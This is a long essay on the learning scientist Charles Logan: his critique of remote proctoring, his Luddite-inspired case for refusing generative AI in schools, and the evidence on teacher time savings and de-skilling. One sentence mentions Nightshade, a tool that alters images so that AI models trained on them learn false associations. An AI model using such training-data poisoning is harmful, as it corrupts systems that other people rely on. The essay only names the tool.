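# Charles Logan, learning scientist and critic of educational technology

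## From English teacher to doctoral student

Charles Logan is a learning scientist who argues that teachers and schools can be right to refuse technologies that harm students, including generative AI. He finished a doctorate at Northwestern University in 2025 with research on generative AI and the Luddites, the English clothworkers who destroyed selected machines in the 1810s. Educators wary of AI in their classrooms go to him for this argument and for tactics. A podcast episode, *Lessons, with Charles Logan* (2025), introduced him as "the go-to person" on AI's spread through education. *Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, 2026), a paper Logan wrote with eight others, made a general case for refusal.

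Educational technology, or edtech, includes the hardware, software and platforms that schools and universities buy or use, and the industry that makes them. Logan works in the learning sciences, an interdisciplinary field whose researchers study how people learn, in and out of school, and use their findings to design better settings for learning. His work belongs to critical studies of edtech, where researchers ask whether a classroom technology works, who gains money or power from it, and who gets hurt. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images or other content on request.

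Downes and Kim objected to critical studies of edtech on the grounds that not all edtech comes from market-minded, product-driven thinking. In *#NotAllEdTech Derails Critical Educational Technology Conversations*, Veletsianos replied that this objection tended to derail the discussion. The objection is still relevant to Logan, whose early criticism targeted a few specific products.

According to the biography on the Cybertraps Podcast, a show about the risks of digital devices, Logan has a bachelor's degree in English from Middlebury College and a master's in educational technology from Michigan State University. He taught high school English for nine years, then became the educational technologist in Ohio State University's College of Education and Human Ecology. The biography doesn't name the high schools or include dates, so it is unclear whether he earned the master's degree while he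 was still teaching. His author page on EdSurge, an edtech news site, lists his Ohio State job title but no articles.

Logan was still working as an educational technologist when universities sent their students home in March 2020. By October he was writing about his "former institution", and by the end of the year he was a doctoral student in the learning sciences at Northwestern.

### The Hybrid Pedagogy article

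Between those two jobs, a dispute over remote proctoring, the monitoring of students who take exams at home, made refusal his subject. SPARC (2021), a coalition that campaigns for open access to research, wrote that a camera usually records the student's surroundings while software tracks eye movements, physical behavior and searches, records the screen, and flags signs of possible cheating. The pandemic made this practice widespread. Ian Linkletter was then a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia. In a talk for BCcampus (2025), which supports the province's colleges and universities, he recalled that more than 50,000 students at the university had to use one such product, Proctorio. Choksi, Ali and colleagues (2024) link a surge of student protest in this period to ambiguities in how universities set the terms for proctoring software.

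On June 5, 2020, Maha Bali, who was preparing a keynote for a conference on online learning, asked on Twitter which educational technology people would un-invent. Logan answered any technology "that frames students as adversaries", and named Proctorio and the plagiarism checker Turnitin. Proctorio objected, and so did its chief executive. He told Bali to include "both sides" in the keynote and assured critics that the product had technical safeguards, but later deleted the tweets.

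Logan replied at length in "Refusal, Partnership, and Countering Educational Technology's Harms", published in the online journal Hybrid Pedagogy on October 21, 2020. The journal belongs to a movement for "critical digital pedagogy". Young (2019) explained in *What Is Critical Digital Pedagogy, and Why Does Higher Ed Need It?* that critical pedagogy encourages students to think about how their teachers teach them and about their place in a wider social setting.

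The article begins with the chief executive's assurances. Even if the company does keep every recording safe, a teacher who makes students film their bedrooms before an exam still tells them that they must be hiding something. Logan considers that message the main harm, and better encryption would not prevent it.

He then turns to his own workplace, which he does not name, though his job there matches the Ohio State post. The university's distance education team had tried to steer teachers away from Proctorio in the spring of 2020. It offered online versions of nine types of assessment, ran a workshop on alternatives to final exams, and told faculty to use a proctored exam only as a last resort. Logan is grateful for that work but thinks he and his colleagues missed an opportunity, because they treated proctoring as a technical problem in which some students might lack a device or a fast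 connection. Nobody warned faculty that the software itself could hurt people. An older help page listed what the tool let an instructor record (audio, webcam, screen), and Logan points out that the sentence left out the students. He does not believe such pages can be neutral, because a page that explains only how to switch the software on helps to keep it in use.

Logan also calls the products of Proctorio, ProctorU and ExamSoft racist and ableist. He writes that their face detection fails on dark skin and that glasses can prevent the software from confirming a student's identity. He adds that proctoring invades privacy and impedes students' thinking during the exam.

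His evidence for all this is mostly second-hand. He relies on news reports from the spring of 2020, on an essay by Shea Swauger that the same journal had run in April, and on a shelf of books about biased algorithms, most of which concern search engines, policing or welfare systems. He gives no error rates for any product and no data from his own campus. Turnitin gets much less than Proctorio: almost every concrete detail is about proctoring, and the plagiarism checker comes in largely by association. (Another article in Hybrid Pedagogy was devoted to the case against Turnitin.)

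Hybrid Pedagogy also names its reviewers, and its *Reviewer* pages for Chris Gilliard and Jessica Knott both list the article. Gilliard was already a well-known critic of the industry, whose 2018 essay "How Ed Tech Is Exploiting Students" is on the reading list in CUNY Graduate Center's *Course Calendar* for a 2020 class on critical edtech. Logan praises Gilliard's Twitter feed in the article, so at least one reviewer was hardly a skeptical outsider. Knott was a learning design manager at Michigan State, according to a 2008 ETC Journal profile updated in 2015. The article is an insider's essay, and its best material is what Logan saw at work.

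Its most widely applicable idea is "the weaponization of care". Logan credits the term to Autumm Caines and Sundi Richard, who introduced it at a 2020 conference on open education to describe care used to justify data surveillance. Care can be weaponized in two ways. A teacher may care so much about the integrity of an exam that the students taking it come second. Or a company may present surveillance as a kindness to students by saying it protects the value of their degrees or prepares them for work. Logan, following Caines and Richard, finds the second way more insidious. Some educators defend monitoring as care in good faith, because teachers can use data on how students are doing to see who needs help. Logan does not discuss that use, and he gives no test for telling sincere care from the weaponized kind. Caines later studied how the products spread. *Back Doors, Trap Doors, and Fourth-Party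 Deals* (Caines and Silverman, 2021) describes partnerships between proctoring firms and other edtech companies that can bring surveillance onto a campus without the university's knowledge.

Logan practiced refusal before he theorized about it. He declined to support Proctorio in his job, and he credits a 2019 keynote by Donna Lanclos with helping him decide. Lanclos had warned that strategic refusal comes from a position of power, and Logan examines his own. He recommended tools to faculty, staff and students, which made him a gatekeeper, and as a white, able-bodied man he could object in a meeting without worrying that colleagues would label him hostile. But he was also a staff member in an office that treated its work as customer service, with five days to close each request, so he could not easily tell a professor no.

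Much of the article is about how support offices are organized. Logan wants them to become partners of the faculty. His model is the digital learning office at Middlebury, his old college, which Amy Collier and Sarah Lohnes Watulak had rebuilt along those lines. Staff there would begin a project with a written charter of shared goals, and the technologist would take part as a professional with views about teaching. Logan also takes up Tressie McMillan Cottom's proposal to move learning technology from administrative units to academic ones.

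He ends with eight requests to people who have power at their institutions:

- design assessments that make proctoring irrelevant;
- listen to students' accounts of harm and publicize them;
- support students who organize against proctoring;
- rewrite help pages to cover surveillance, racism, ableism and the profit companies make from student data;
- call out abusive conduct by companies and their executives, and defend colleagues who face lawsuits;
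- refuse to adopt or support proctoring and other harmful edtech;
- question a company's ethics before buying from it;
- build partnerships among students, staff and faculty.

Proctorio had sued Linkletter, who had criticized the company online. The list ranges from changing the wording on a website to outright refusal, and most of the options are open to someone without the authority to cancel a contract. Logan did not yet have a formal definition of refusal; he and his co-authors published one in 2026.

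### The case for proctoring, and Logan's reply

In the 2020 article Logan treats exam integrity mainly as marketing language, but universities also have real reasons to protect it. The usual reasons for proctoring, which Linkletter lists in the slides for BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025), are accreditation, exam security and the value of the credential. A university that certifies nurses or engineers owes something to the people who will depend on them, and honest students lose out when others get the same grade by cheating. Proctoring companies made versions of this argument. ProctorU's chief executive said that without proctoring, cheating would increase and threaten all of higher education. Others pointed out that schools have always watched students during exams.

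Logan took up these defenses a year later, by then at Northwestern, in *Toward Abolishing Online Proctoring* (2021). He rejects the comparison with an ordinary exam hall, where a proctor does not ask to see a student's bedroom or watch each face solely for signs of guilt. A US court ruled against room scans in 2022, according to Linkletter's slides for BCcampus.

He also had better evidence than before. From January 2019 Proctorio had promised on its homepage that its software "eliminates human error" and bias. On April 19, 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies against claiming that their algorithms could do away with bias. Within days Proctorio was saying only that its software "attempts to remove" it, and by the time Logan wrote, the company had dropped that sentence too. This retreat on the point in dispute is stronger evidence than the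 general literature on biased algorithms.

The essay includes vivid testimony from students. Femi Yemi-Ese, at the University of Texas at Austin, described keeping a light shining into his eyes for a whole exam so that the camera would recognize him. After the software flagged a hand near her face, a student at Tarrant County College had to explain to a professor that she has trichotillomania, a hair-pulling disorder. These accounts establish that the harms happen, but not how often they happen across a large number of exams. Proctorio's chief executive put that company's total for 2020 at 25 million.

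Logan's complaint about neutral help pages is better supported. He cites a study by Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos, who examined 100 randomly chosen US and Canadian college websites and found none that took a critical stance on proctoring tools or addressed the ethics of student surveillance. He also criticizes his new university, Northwestern, for a page that told students they might need more lighting without explaining why. He mocked up a replacement page with the words "racist, ableist, and privacy-invading" in the middle, and conceded that few universities would adopt it.

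Logan's answer to cheating is to change the exam. In 2020 the University of Michigan–Dearborn, where Caines worked, strongly recommended that faculty avoid proctoring but did not ban it. The campus hired two more instructional designers on two-year contracts, paid graders to help in large courses, and helped faculty write "authentic" assessments, which draw on reflection and work with other people. Logan admires this approach but regards it as a reform on the way to abolition. His reply to the integrity argument is incomplete because he gives no figures for cheating before and after, and the plan took money that many colleges would not have, especially for a first-year course with hundreds of students.

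Another reply, which Logan barely uses, is that proctoring software does not work. Linkletter argues this in BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*, where he declines to call the systems "tools" because tools work, and cites a University of Twente study of Proctorio's efficacy. If he is right, a university gives up little security by dropping the software. Logan would reject even a system that caught every cheat, because it would still treat every student as a suspect. Readers who think some exams justify suspicion will disagree with him on this point.

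### Refusal before chatbots

Logan took the idea of refusal to a wider audience on December 31, 2020, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a 47-minute interview, Cybertraps Podcast's *Refusing Educational Technology with Charles Logan* (2020). The sponsor was IXL, which sells learning software to school districts. The hosts described the topic as "refusal strategies for harmful ed tech", so refusal already meant a set of methods that other people could learn, and it applied to edtech in general, not just proctoring.

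He and Caines also ran public #AnnotateEdTech events, at which educators commented together in the margins of texts about edtech. The prompts he posted in August 2022 on Hypothesis (2022), a web annotation service that is itself edtech, gave readers a way to apply the skepticism of the earlier articles. He asked them to use what he called the Baldwin Test for educational technology, which has seven parts. Readers should say as exactly as possible what the technology is and how it works, point out where corporate or government secrecy prevents them from understanding it, name the companies that make and spread it, and attribute agency to the people who build and use it, never to the technology. The last three parts cover the theory of learning behind the product, its effects on teaching and its impact on the environment.

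## Doctoral work on generative AI and the Luddites

Three months after Logan posted the Baldwin Test prompts, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI became the subject of his dissertation. In 2020 he had objected to help pages that covered how to switch on proctoring software but not whether to use it. By 2024 he was making much the same objection to lessons in "AI literacy". His earlier remedies were harder to apply to generative AI, because a university can drop Proctorio and rewrite its exams, but students can open a chatbot at home whatever the university buys. Logan turned to the Luddites for a model of collective resistance.

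Logan also wrote a lesson on "critical digital citizenship" with Amy Chapman, Dan Krutka and Swati Mehta. Civics of Technology, a community of teachers and researchers, publishes it in a free curriculum. The lesson builds on the work of Sepehr Vakil and uses two documentaries produced by young people. Digital citizenship lessons usually teach students to manage their reputations online, but the four wanted theirs to deal with injustice. Another lesson in the curriculum spends three to five days on the question "Should we be more like the Luddites?" Students decide whether the Luddites were right to protest as they did, and how people should protest exploitative technologies now.

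### The review of "Blood in the Machine"

Logan has written much of his work on the Luddites with T. Philip Nichols and Antero Garcia. Nichols, an education professor at Baylor University in Texas, used to teach high school English, as Logan did, and has a master's degree in the history and sociology of science, according to CITE Journal's *T. Philip Nichols*. The National Council of Teachers of English gave him its Media Literacy Award in 2024, according to Baylor University. Garcia teaches in Stanford's Graduate School of Education. He and Nichols had already written "Platform Studies in Education" for the Harvard Educational Review.

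In January 2024 the three reviewed *Blood in the Machine*, by Los Angeles Times technology columnist Brian Merchant, for the Los Angeles Review of Books. According to Business Standard's *The Luddites of Big Tech*, Merchant drew on extensive archival material and the work of earlier historians, and connected the Luddites' troubles with those of workers today. Logan later recommended the book for its parallels between the Luddites and gig workers organizing against app companies.

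Garcia, Logan and Nichols (2024) applied the parallel to schools in *Inspiration from the Luddites*. They wrote that the Luddites' militancy "might be a necessary entry point" for teachers, students and caregivers who want to take an antagonistic stance toward AI and create a new "commons" (resources that a community holds and manages together). The antagonism was new for Logan, who in 2020 had mostly asked people to use the powers their jobs gave them, by rewriting a help page or designing a different exam.

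### What the Luddites broke, and why

DJangi (2025) recounts in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* that raiders broke into a knitting manufacturer's shop in Arnold, near Nottingham, in March 1811 to smash the knitting frames. Attacks continued on and off until 1816. The raiders said they took orders from Ned Ludd, a mythical apprentice who had supposedly smashed a stocking frame to protest his employer's cruelty.

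Workers in different regions broke different machines. Nottinghamshire stockingers knitted on frames of a kind that had existed for two centuries. They objected to employers who cut their pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut pieces of cloth. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which did the same work with far fewer skilled men. In Lancashire, the targets included power looms.

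Logan, Nichols and Garcia told this history to teachers in "Teach Like a Luddite", an article in the Winter 2025 issue of the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan. They describe the Luddites as skilled operators of complex machinery who welcomed inventions that improved their craft and opposed only the use of automation to cut costs at the expense of safety, wages and quality. This description partly fits the Nottinghamshire stockingers, who objected to how machines were used and worked the same machines they broke. But their basic machine was old, so the point about automation fits them less well. In Yorkshire, new machinery was replacing the croppers, but it is hard to imagine a way of using a shearing frame that would have kept most of them in work, so their quarrel was closer to one with the machine itself. A teacher who worries that a chatbot will replace her is in the croppers' position,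 while one who objects to how her district makes her use it has more in common with the stockingers.

The article also claims that the Luddites turned machine-breaking, already an established form of protest, into a "coordinated and principled movement". It cites E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), in which Thompson found disciplined organization and, at times, something close to insurrection. Malcolm Thomis took a narrower view in *The Luddites* (1970), treating machine-breaking as a weapon in industrial disputes that differed from region to region. He distrusted the evidence for a wider revolutionary conspiracy, much of which came from spies and informers with reasons to exaggerate.

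The case for coordination is good within Nottinghamshire, where bands broke particular employers' frames and left others standing, which took planning and local knowledge. The case is much weaker between regions, because a name and a style of threatening letter can spread through newspapers and gossip without any common command. Logan and his co-authors note that the Midland Luddites relied on letters more than the Yorkshire ones did. They also treat the force the Crown needed to suppress the Luddites as a sign of how strong the Luddite networks were. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, but that number is better evidence of its wartime alarm than of links between Midland stockingers and Yorkshire croppers.

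"Principled" also needs qualifying. It describes the choice of targets in Nottinghamshire fairly well, but in Yorkshire croppers shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall, in April 1812. The authorities hanged George Mellor and two others for the murder in January 1813, and fourteen more men for other offenses the same month. None of this appears in the magazine article, though a teacher who takes the Luddites as a model will eventually hear about it.

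Logan had been more careful the year before in a long interview with Nick Covington, *Toward a Luddite Pedagogy in the "Age of AI" w/ Charles Logan*, for the Human Restoration Project, which promotes progressive education. He said that the Luddites' regional projects were only loosely connected and had no uniform beliefs or goals, and that people still debate how organized they were. He also said he was no expert, had done "some light reading", and wanted listeners to put an asterisk next to anything he told them. This account is compatible with Thomis's, unlike the magazine version, which depends on Thompson being right.

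Some critics on the left think the Luddites are a poor model, however well they organized. In *Against the Luddites*, the blogger segyges follows Karl Marx in arguing that they attacked the machine but not the economic system behind it, and that unions and political parties later achieved what machine-breaking could not. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot", which segyges takes as a concession that it was not yet politics. But unions were illegal in England at the time, and a stockinger who broke only the frames of employers who underpaid was targeting the employer. The Luddites' defeat is a harder objection for Logan to answer. He and his co-authors reply in part that the Luddites' letter-writing campaigns made them a household name. That was a success of a kind, but it did not save the croppers' trade.

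### Three waves

Logan, Nichols and Garcia divide the history of Luddism into three waves. Logan described these waves to Covington while he, Nichols and Garcia were still writing about them. The first wave was the clothworkers. The second began in the 1970s among environmentalists, Quakers and other pacifists who distrusted nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and Logan names the writer Kirkpatrick Sale as one of its leaders. Its members shared a set of beliefs and mostly gave up sabotage. The third wave is the present one and includes technology critics such as Merchant and Paris Marx.

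Sale's own chronology in *The Neo-Luddites* begins later, in March 1990, when the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" to give people troubled by modern technology some legitimacy. Opposition to nuclear power was under way in the 1970s, so both accounts can be true, but then the second wave includes many people who did not call themselves Luddites at the time. Matthew Smith objects to using the word so broadly in Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*. He complains that even historians use "Luddite" for machine-breakers in general, and that the word loses its particular historical meaning. Logan concedes that the term is "very fluid" and that most of the people who have claimed it are white men, and he does not insist that anyone adopt it.

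Logan owes most to Audrey Watters, a historian and critic of edtech, for his use of the idea in education, and he calls himself an "avowed" fan of hers. The Stimpunks foundation's site quotes at length from her essay on "Luddite sensibilities". In it, Watters writes that a Luddite pedagogy opposes machines in the hands of companies, police and data-driven school administrators, but does not mean making everyone put away their laptops. It counts students among the workers, since people call what they do "school work". She describes it as a pedagogy "of refusal and of care". Logan had paired refusal and care in his 2020 article on proctoring, where he defended refusal and warned against care that served as an excuse for surveillance.

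Watters in turn draws on "Toward a Luddite Pedagogy", which a writer using the name Torn Halves published in Hybrid Pedagogy in 2014, years before ChatGPT. Torn Halves attacked the claim that technology frees children from the burden of learning in groups by sending each one on a personal journey. Logan's main target in 2024 was a new version of that claim.

### Sal Khan and the chatbot tutor

Sal Khan founded Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online. In *Brave New Words* (2024), he argued that AI would revolutionize education, chiefly by giving every student a personal chatbot tutor. Logan had been criticizing the book on social media, and he told Covington that it was the "same dog and pony show" Khan had been putting on for years.

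Logan's case is mostly historical and comes from Watters's book *Teaching Machines*, which opens with an anecdote about Khan. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted machines that would let each pupil work alone and get immediate feedback. He hoped to bring them to Harlem and other poor neighborhoods. Logan thinks Khan likewise offers a device as the cure for social problems that go back decades or centuries. He also sees the endorsements on the cover of Khan's book as a sign of who its allies are, including Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Teach for America founder Wendy Kopp. Logan considers Teach for America's approach to staffing poor schools a problem in itself.

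None of this settles whether a chatbot can teach algebra. Skinner's machines could have failed for reasons that do not apply to a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and a list of admirers shows who stands to gain, not whether students learn. Logan cited no trial of an AI tutor in the interview. He, Nichols and Garcia later granted in Phi Delta Kappan that the failure of earlier inventions does not guarantee that AI will fail too, but said it should make schools wary. Logan also hears an echo of the early industrialists in Khan's book, because it proposes to automate part of what it is to be a student or a teacher. Someone could reject the tutor on those grounds even if it raised test scores.

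Logan admits that the Luddites' best-known tactic, smashing machines, is little use against generative AI. "You can't easily smash a chatbot," he told Covington. A student could smash the school's Chromebook but would probably have to pay for it. Logan thinks too few of today's self-described Luddites acknowledge this limit.

Of the substitutes Logan considered, the closest to sabotage was Nightshade, a program that alters images so that an AI model trained on them learns false associations. Nightshade may help an artist whose work a company has copied without permission, but it has no effect on a text chatbot that a school district has already bought. Logan also suggested organizing and mockery. He admires *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a show on which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna debunk inflated claims about AI, and he regards their ridicule as a form of public teaching. He and his co-authors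 drew on ideas like these to develop what they call Luddite praxis, which for teachers means playfulness, tactics suited to the place, and networks.

### AI literacy and the ecologies of a chatbot

Schools have mostly responded to chatbots with lessons in AI literacy. Students learn that a chatbot predicts text, that its answers can be false or biased, and that handing them in may count as plagiarism. Logan considers these lessons important but too narrow, because they are usually based on the assumption that students should use the technology and cover only how to use it carefully. He credits Nichols and others with the idea that technology companies have "captured" AI literacy. A company that supplies the curriculum can admit that its product is biased, leave teachers to deal with the bias, and still present the product as necessary. Logan would support a broader AI literacy in which students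 could conclude that AI does not belong in their school.

His alternative is an ecological framework, which he developed in the paper "Learning About and Against Generative AI". In the interview, he explained that students use it to look beyond the screen at the labor, materials and money behind a product.

A tutoring chatbot on a school laptop can serve as an example. In a standard literacy lesson, students would check one of its answers for mistakes. To map its ecology they would start from the same answer and work outward. One line leads to the people who label training data, often in the global South, some of whom spend their days sorting traumatic material. Another goes to the data center, and from there to the mines that supply its chips, the water that cools its servers and the power plants that run it. A third follows the profits to people such as Gates and Sam Altman, the head of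 OpenAI. It also takes in the beliefs of the industry's leaders, some of which the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace back to eugenics. (Logan called his own summary of that last argument "slapdash".)

Logan cares most about the environmental criticism of AI, because today's students will live with the effects of climate change. On the day of the interview, he had seen a report that the United States would keep burning coal partly to meet demand from AI. He had written online that AI was supposedly revolutionizing the future of education while "making the actual future increasingly bleak".

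Logan's framework identifies harms that a lesson about wrong answers would miss, but he offers no way to weigh them. He gives no figure for the electricity or water used when one class uses a chatbot, and he acknowledges that the servers he describes also support the rest of the internet. A student who mapped a video site would also find mines and data centers. To justify refusing the chatbot and keeping the videos, a school would need to know how much each one uses and how its students benefit.

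Covington also raised listeners' point that AI can help disabled people and can translate and transcribe. Logan cited Te Hiku Media in response, a Māori organization in New Zealand that builds language tools from recordings of several generations of speakers. It asked people for their consent, works with the community and does not try to grow as large as possible. By Logan's account, it also turned down large technology companies, probably including OpenAI, that wanted its model or its help. He called it the best example he had found of a third way between having AI and not having it, and he wanted funding to go to small do-it-yourself groups instead of a few large companies.

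In 2024 Logan objected to the concentration of power in a few companies, not to every use of AI, and he thought the Luddites had objected to concentrated power too. But the example of Te Hiku Media answers only part of what the listeners had asked. A deaf student who needs captions this semester will probably get them from a large company's product, and can't wait for a community project that may exist in ten years. Stimpunks, which lists the interview among its resources on Luddism, takes a different position on devices. It wants schools to build phones and laptops into learning instead of banning them, and argues that tools matter most to the people with the fewest capabilities of their own. It considers this Luddism too, because the student controls the tools.

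In January 2025, Logan recorded *Lessons, with Charles Logan* with Mél Hogan. They discussed how professors can refuse edtech and teach students to resist it. They also questioned whether "AI-proofing", the attempt to design courses that a chatbot cannot get a student through, was the right way to deal with AI. When he wrote about proctoring, Logan had recommended changing the exam. That advice is harder to apply to chatbots, because they can write the kind of take-home essay that made proctoring unnecessary.

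### The journal article and the dissertation

Nichols, Logan and Garcia wrote about Luddism for academics in 2025 in "Generative AI and the (Re)turn to Luddism", published in Learning, Media and Technology. In Phi Delta Kappan that year, they argued that the Luddites had cared about who controlled a machine, how they used it and whose interests it served. On this view, technological change results from choices that people can contest, and a school that calls AI inevitable has given up its part in those choices. They also said the comparison is limited because AI products, unlike power looms, record what their users do. The products log what students write, click and get wrong, and companies can use the data to automate more of the teaching. Surveillance, Logan's first subject, thus became part of his case against generative AI.

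He finished his doctorate the same year with the dissertation *A Future to Fight For* (2025). Its aim, according to the subtitle, is to resist and reimagine AI in education through "technoskeptical inquiry, speculative design, and ideological sensemaking".

Nichols helped write the literature on the first of these terms. In *What Relationships Do We Want with Technology*, Pleasants, Krutka and Nichols (2023) proposed that science, social studies and English teachers should all help students to think critically and make informed decisions about technologies. They also devised a "technoskeptical iceberg", which Civics of Technology publishes for teachers. It has a technical dimension (how a technology works and what it does to health and the environment), a psycho-social one (how it changes the way people think and deal with each other) and a political one (who decides about it, and who should).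 Students can examine each dimension at the surface, treating the technology as a tool with predictable results, or more deeply, treating it as part of a system that reflects values such as efficiency or justice.

Speculative design generally means inventing objects or settings from a possible future so that people can argue about whether they want that future. Ideological sensemaking is a learning scientist's term for how people use their society's shared beliefs to interpret an issue. The ProQuest catalog record lists no adviser and has no abstract, so it gives no information about how Logan combined the three, who took part in the research, or what he found.

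## The Northwestern fellowship and advice to teachers

Logan was still a doctoral candidate on July 14, 2025, when Bender and Hanna (2025) interviewed him in *Et Tu, American Federation of Teachers?* on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a show he admired. By September 16, Chi Hack Night's advertisement for his online talk, *The Civics of Technology Project* (2025), listed him as a postdoctoral research fellow at Northwestern's Center for Responsible Technology, Policy, and Public Dialogue. The fellowship seems to have lasted about a year at most. *Lessons From Luddites* (2026), a newsletter from the University of Colorado's National Education Policy Center, still listed him at Northwestern in April 2026. By November, Binghamton University's *Contact FRI* listed him as a research assistant professor of AI and Society.

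Logan now works at Binghamton University, a public university in New York State, in a program that puts first-year students into research groups for three semesters. The university advertised a research educator's post in the program as a full-time job with a renewable three-year term, preferably starting in August 2026. The AI & Society group was due to begin that fall. According to Binghamton's *FRI Research Streams*, the group's students do qualitative research on AI in fields such as education and health care, and treat the technology as a product of history, politics and economics. This approach is close to the ecological mapping that Logan had proposed for schools.

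The Northwestern center was new when Logan joined it. Northwestern University's *New Center to Guide Ethical Tech Policy* (2025) reports that the center opened with a symposium in September 2025 and was partly funded by a $1 million grant from the Kapor Foundation, which works to diversify the technology industry. Its directors are Claudia Haase, a developmental psychologist, and Sepehr Vakil, whose research Logan had used in his lesson on digital citizenship. Vakil earned two degrees in electrical engineering before a doctorate in education, according to Connected Learning Summit's *Sepehr Vakil*.

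Logan argued for refusal, but several speakers at the center's launch wanted more AI. Elizabeth Gerber, who studies how people use computers, imagined a dyslexic student with personalized AI tools and a farmer who uses AI to expand her business. Nichole Pinkard, a professor of learning sciences, said AI could help cities see which children take part in programs at schools, parks and libraries. The filmmaker Dan Perlman was warier, and said he didn't understand a creative process without struggle. Abdelnasser Rashid, an Illinois state legislator, described new state laws, including one to protect educators from being replaced by automation.

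### OpenAI's plans for colleges

On the podcast, Logan discussed a New York Times report on OpenAI's plan for "AI-native universities", where students would have AI assistants from orientation to graduation. California State University had already bought ChatGPT for 460,000 students, under a contract that Hanna said was worth $16.9 million. Logan thought OpenAI wanted to turn higher education into an asset it could charge rent on. He told professors and staff who were building their own chatbots to consider whether those chatbots would replace them.

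He also distrusted the argument that universities should buy chatbots so that poorer students get the same access as richer ones. He cited McMillan Cottom's idea of "predatory inclusion", in which a business brings in people a market used to exclude, but on terms that harm them. In his view, access to a chatbot does nothing about the discrimination that put those students behind. He expected OpenAI to get students hooked and then charge them more, including for privacy, since the university version already had protections the free one lacked.

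Some university administrators had reasonably argued to Hanna that students will use ChatGPT anyway, so a university that buys a license at least gets them better privacy terms. Hanna answered that the university still has to trust the company's terms of use. That is true, but students with free accounts also have to trust the company, and their privacy terms are weaker. Logan's prediction about rising prices is a good reason to avoid a long contract, but it doesn't help students who are already using the free version.

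Cal State's chief information officer had invited people worried about the environment or bias to "join in, help us shape the future". Logan found this insulting. He said that educators have little time and that OpenAI will do what is best for itself whatever they advise. He wanted them to put their effort into resistance instead, and a few months later he published advice on how to resist.

### Where the saved time goes

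"Teach Like a Luddite", the magazine article Logan wrote with Nichols and Garcia, is mainly about what happens when a company offers to take over part of a teacher's work, and it uses the history of the Luddites to support its argument. It lists earlier examples that companies sold as an end to drudgery, including automated testing machines in 1926, Scantron forms in 1972 and Khan Academy's lessons in 2008.

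They argue in Phi Delta Kappan that greater efficiency raises employers' expectations and leaves the workload as heavy as before. Time is "never saved, just reallocated," they write, because a teacher who lets AI plan lessons or grade essays then spends that time managing platforms, fixing technical problems and entering data.

They base the general point on *More Work for Mother* (1983), Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of household technology. Cowan found that washing machines and vacuum cleaners made single chores easier without giving housewives much more leisure, because standards of cleanliness rose and mothers took over work that servants or other relatives had done. The book is a good precedent but weak support for "never". American women's hours of housework fell by almost half between the 1960s and 2010, largely because more women took paid jobs and had fewer children. Teachers, unlike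 housewives, also have employers, contracts and sometimes unions, all of which affect what happens to any time they save.

The article cites none of the direct evidence about teachers. That evidence includes a randomized trial with 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools, published in December 2024 by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools. One group used ChatGPT, with a guide, to plan lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, and the other agreed to plan without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on this planning, 31 percent less than the other group's 81.5 minutes. Reviewers who didn't know which teachers had used ChatGPT compared a sample of the materials and found no difference in quality.

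So a chatbot can save time on a task, and the chatbots in that trial are now several generations old. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation, American teachers who used AI every week estimated a much larger saving of 5.9 hours a week. That figure covers all their work, while the English trial covered one subject for two year groups. But the English result is much more reliable, because the survey had no comparison group and relied on guesses by teachers who had chosen to use AI.

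Neither number measures whether the teachers went home earlier. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to measuring this in a 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching. People who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Most said they spent it on other work, and few took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created new tasks, even for some people who never used them. Teachers, for example, now had to check whether students had written their homework with ChatGPT.

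Logan and his two co-authors are therefore wrong that time is never saved, if they mean time on a particular task, but they are probably right that most of the saved time goes to other work. They have no evidence for their claim about what that other work is. A teacher who stops writing worksheets might spend the 25 minutes with a student who can't follow the lesson, as the vendor promised, or her principal might give her another class. Which of these happens depends on who controls her timetable, and a union could bargain over that. The three say the Luddites asked this kind of question about machines.

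### De-skilling and its costs

The article's second argument is that AI de-skills teachers, a claim that would hold even if AI saved them hours every week. De-skilling means breaking skilled work into simpler or automated tasks, so that the worker's expertise matters less. The education scholar Michael Apple applied the idea in the 1980s to packaged curricula that scripted what teachers said. Logan, Nichols and Garcia apply it to grading. A teacher who reads a student's essay corrects mistakes and also learns how the student thinks and what he cares about. If software reads the essay, she gets a score but not that knowledge, and her next lesson is worse.

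This is the most persuasive part of the article, because it describes a loss that a comparison of grades would miss. Even if software matched a teacher's marks on every essay, a teacher who used it would know less about her students. The English trial doesn't resolve the question, because it covered planning instead of grading. It was also short, and its participants already knew how to plan a lesson, so it is weak evidence about someone who starts teaching with a chatbot and never learns to plan.

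Evidence that people lose skills they stop using comes from medicine. In a 2025 study at four Polish clinics, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop, and reading essays is a different skill from watching a screen for polyps. Still, the result makes the worry about teachers more credible than an analogy with cloth does.

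The argument is weaker for work that takes no particular skill. Few teachers learn much about a child by formatting a worksheet or typing attendance figures into two systems. Logan and his co-authors concede that automation has an obvious appeal for people overloaded with paperwork, but they don't distinguish the tasks teachers should keep from those they could automate. A new teacher who has to cover a subject she never studied might also plan better lessons with help.

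The three also say that biased AI has marked down bilingual students' writing and flagged too many students of color as "at risk". Their sources date from 2019 and 2020 and describe older systems, so a school would have to test a current product to know whether it does the same.

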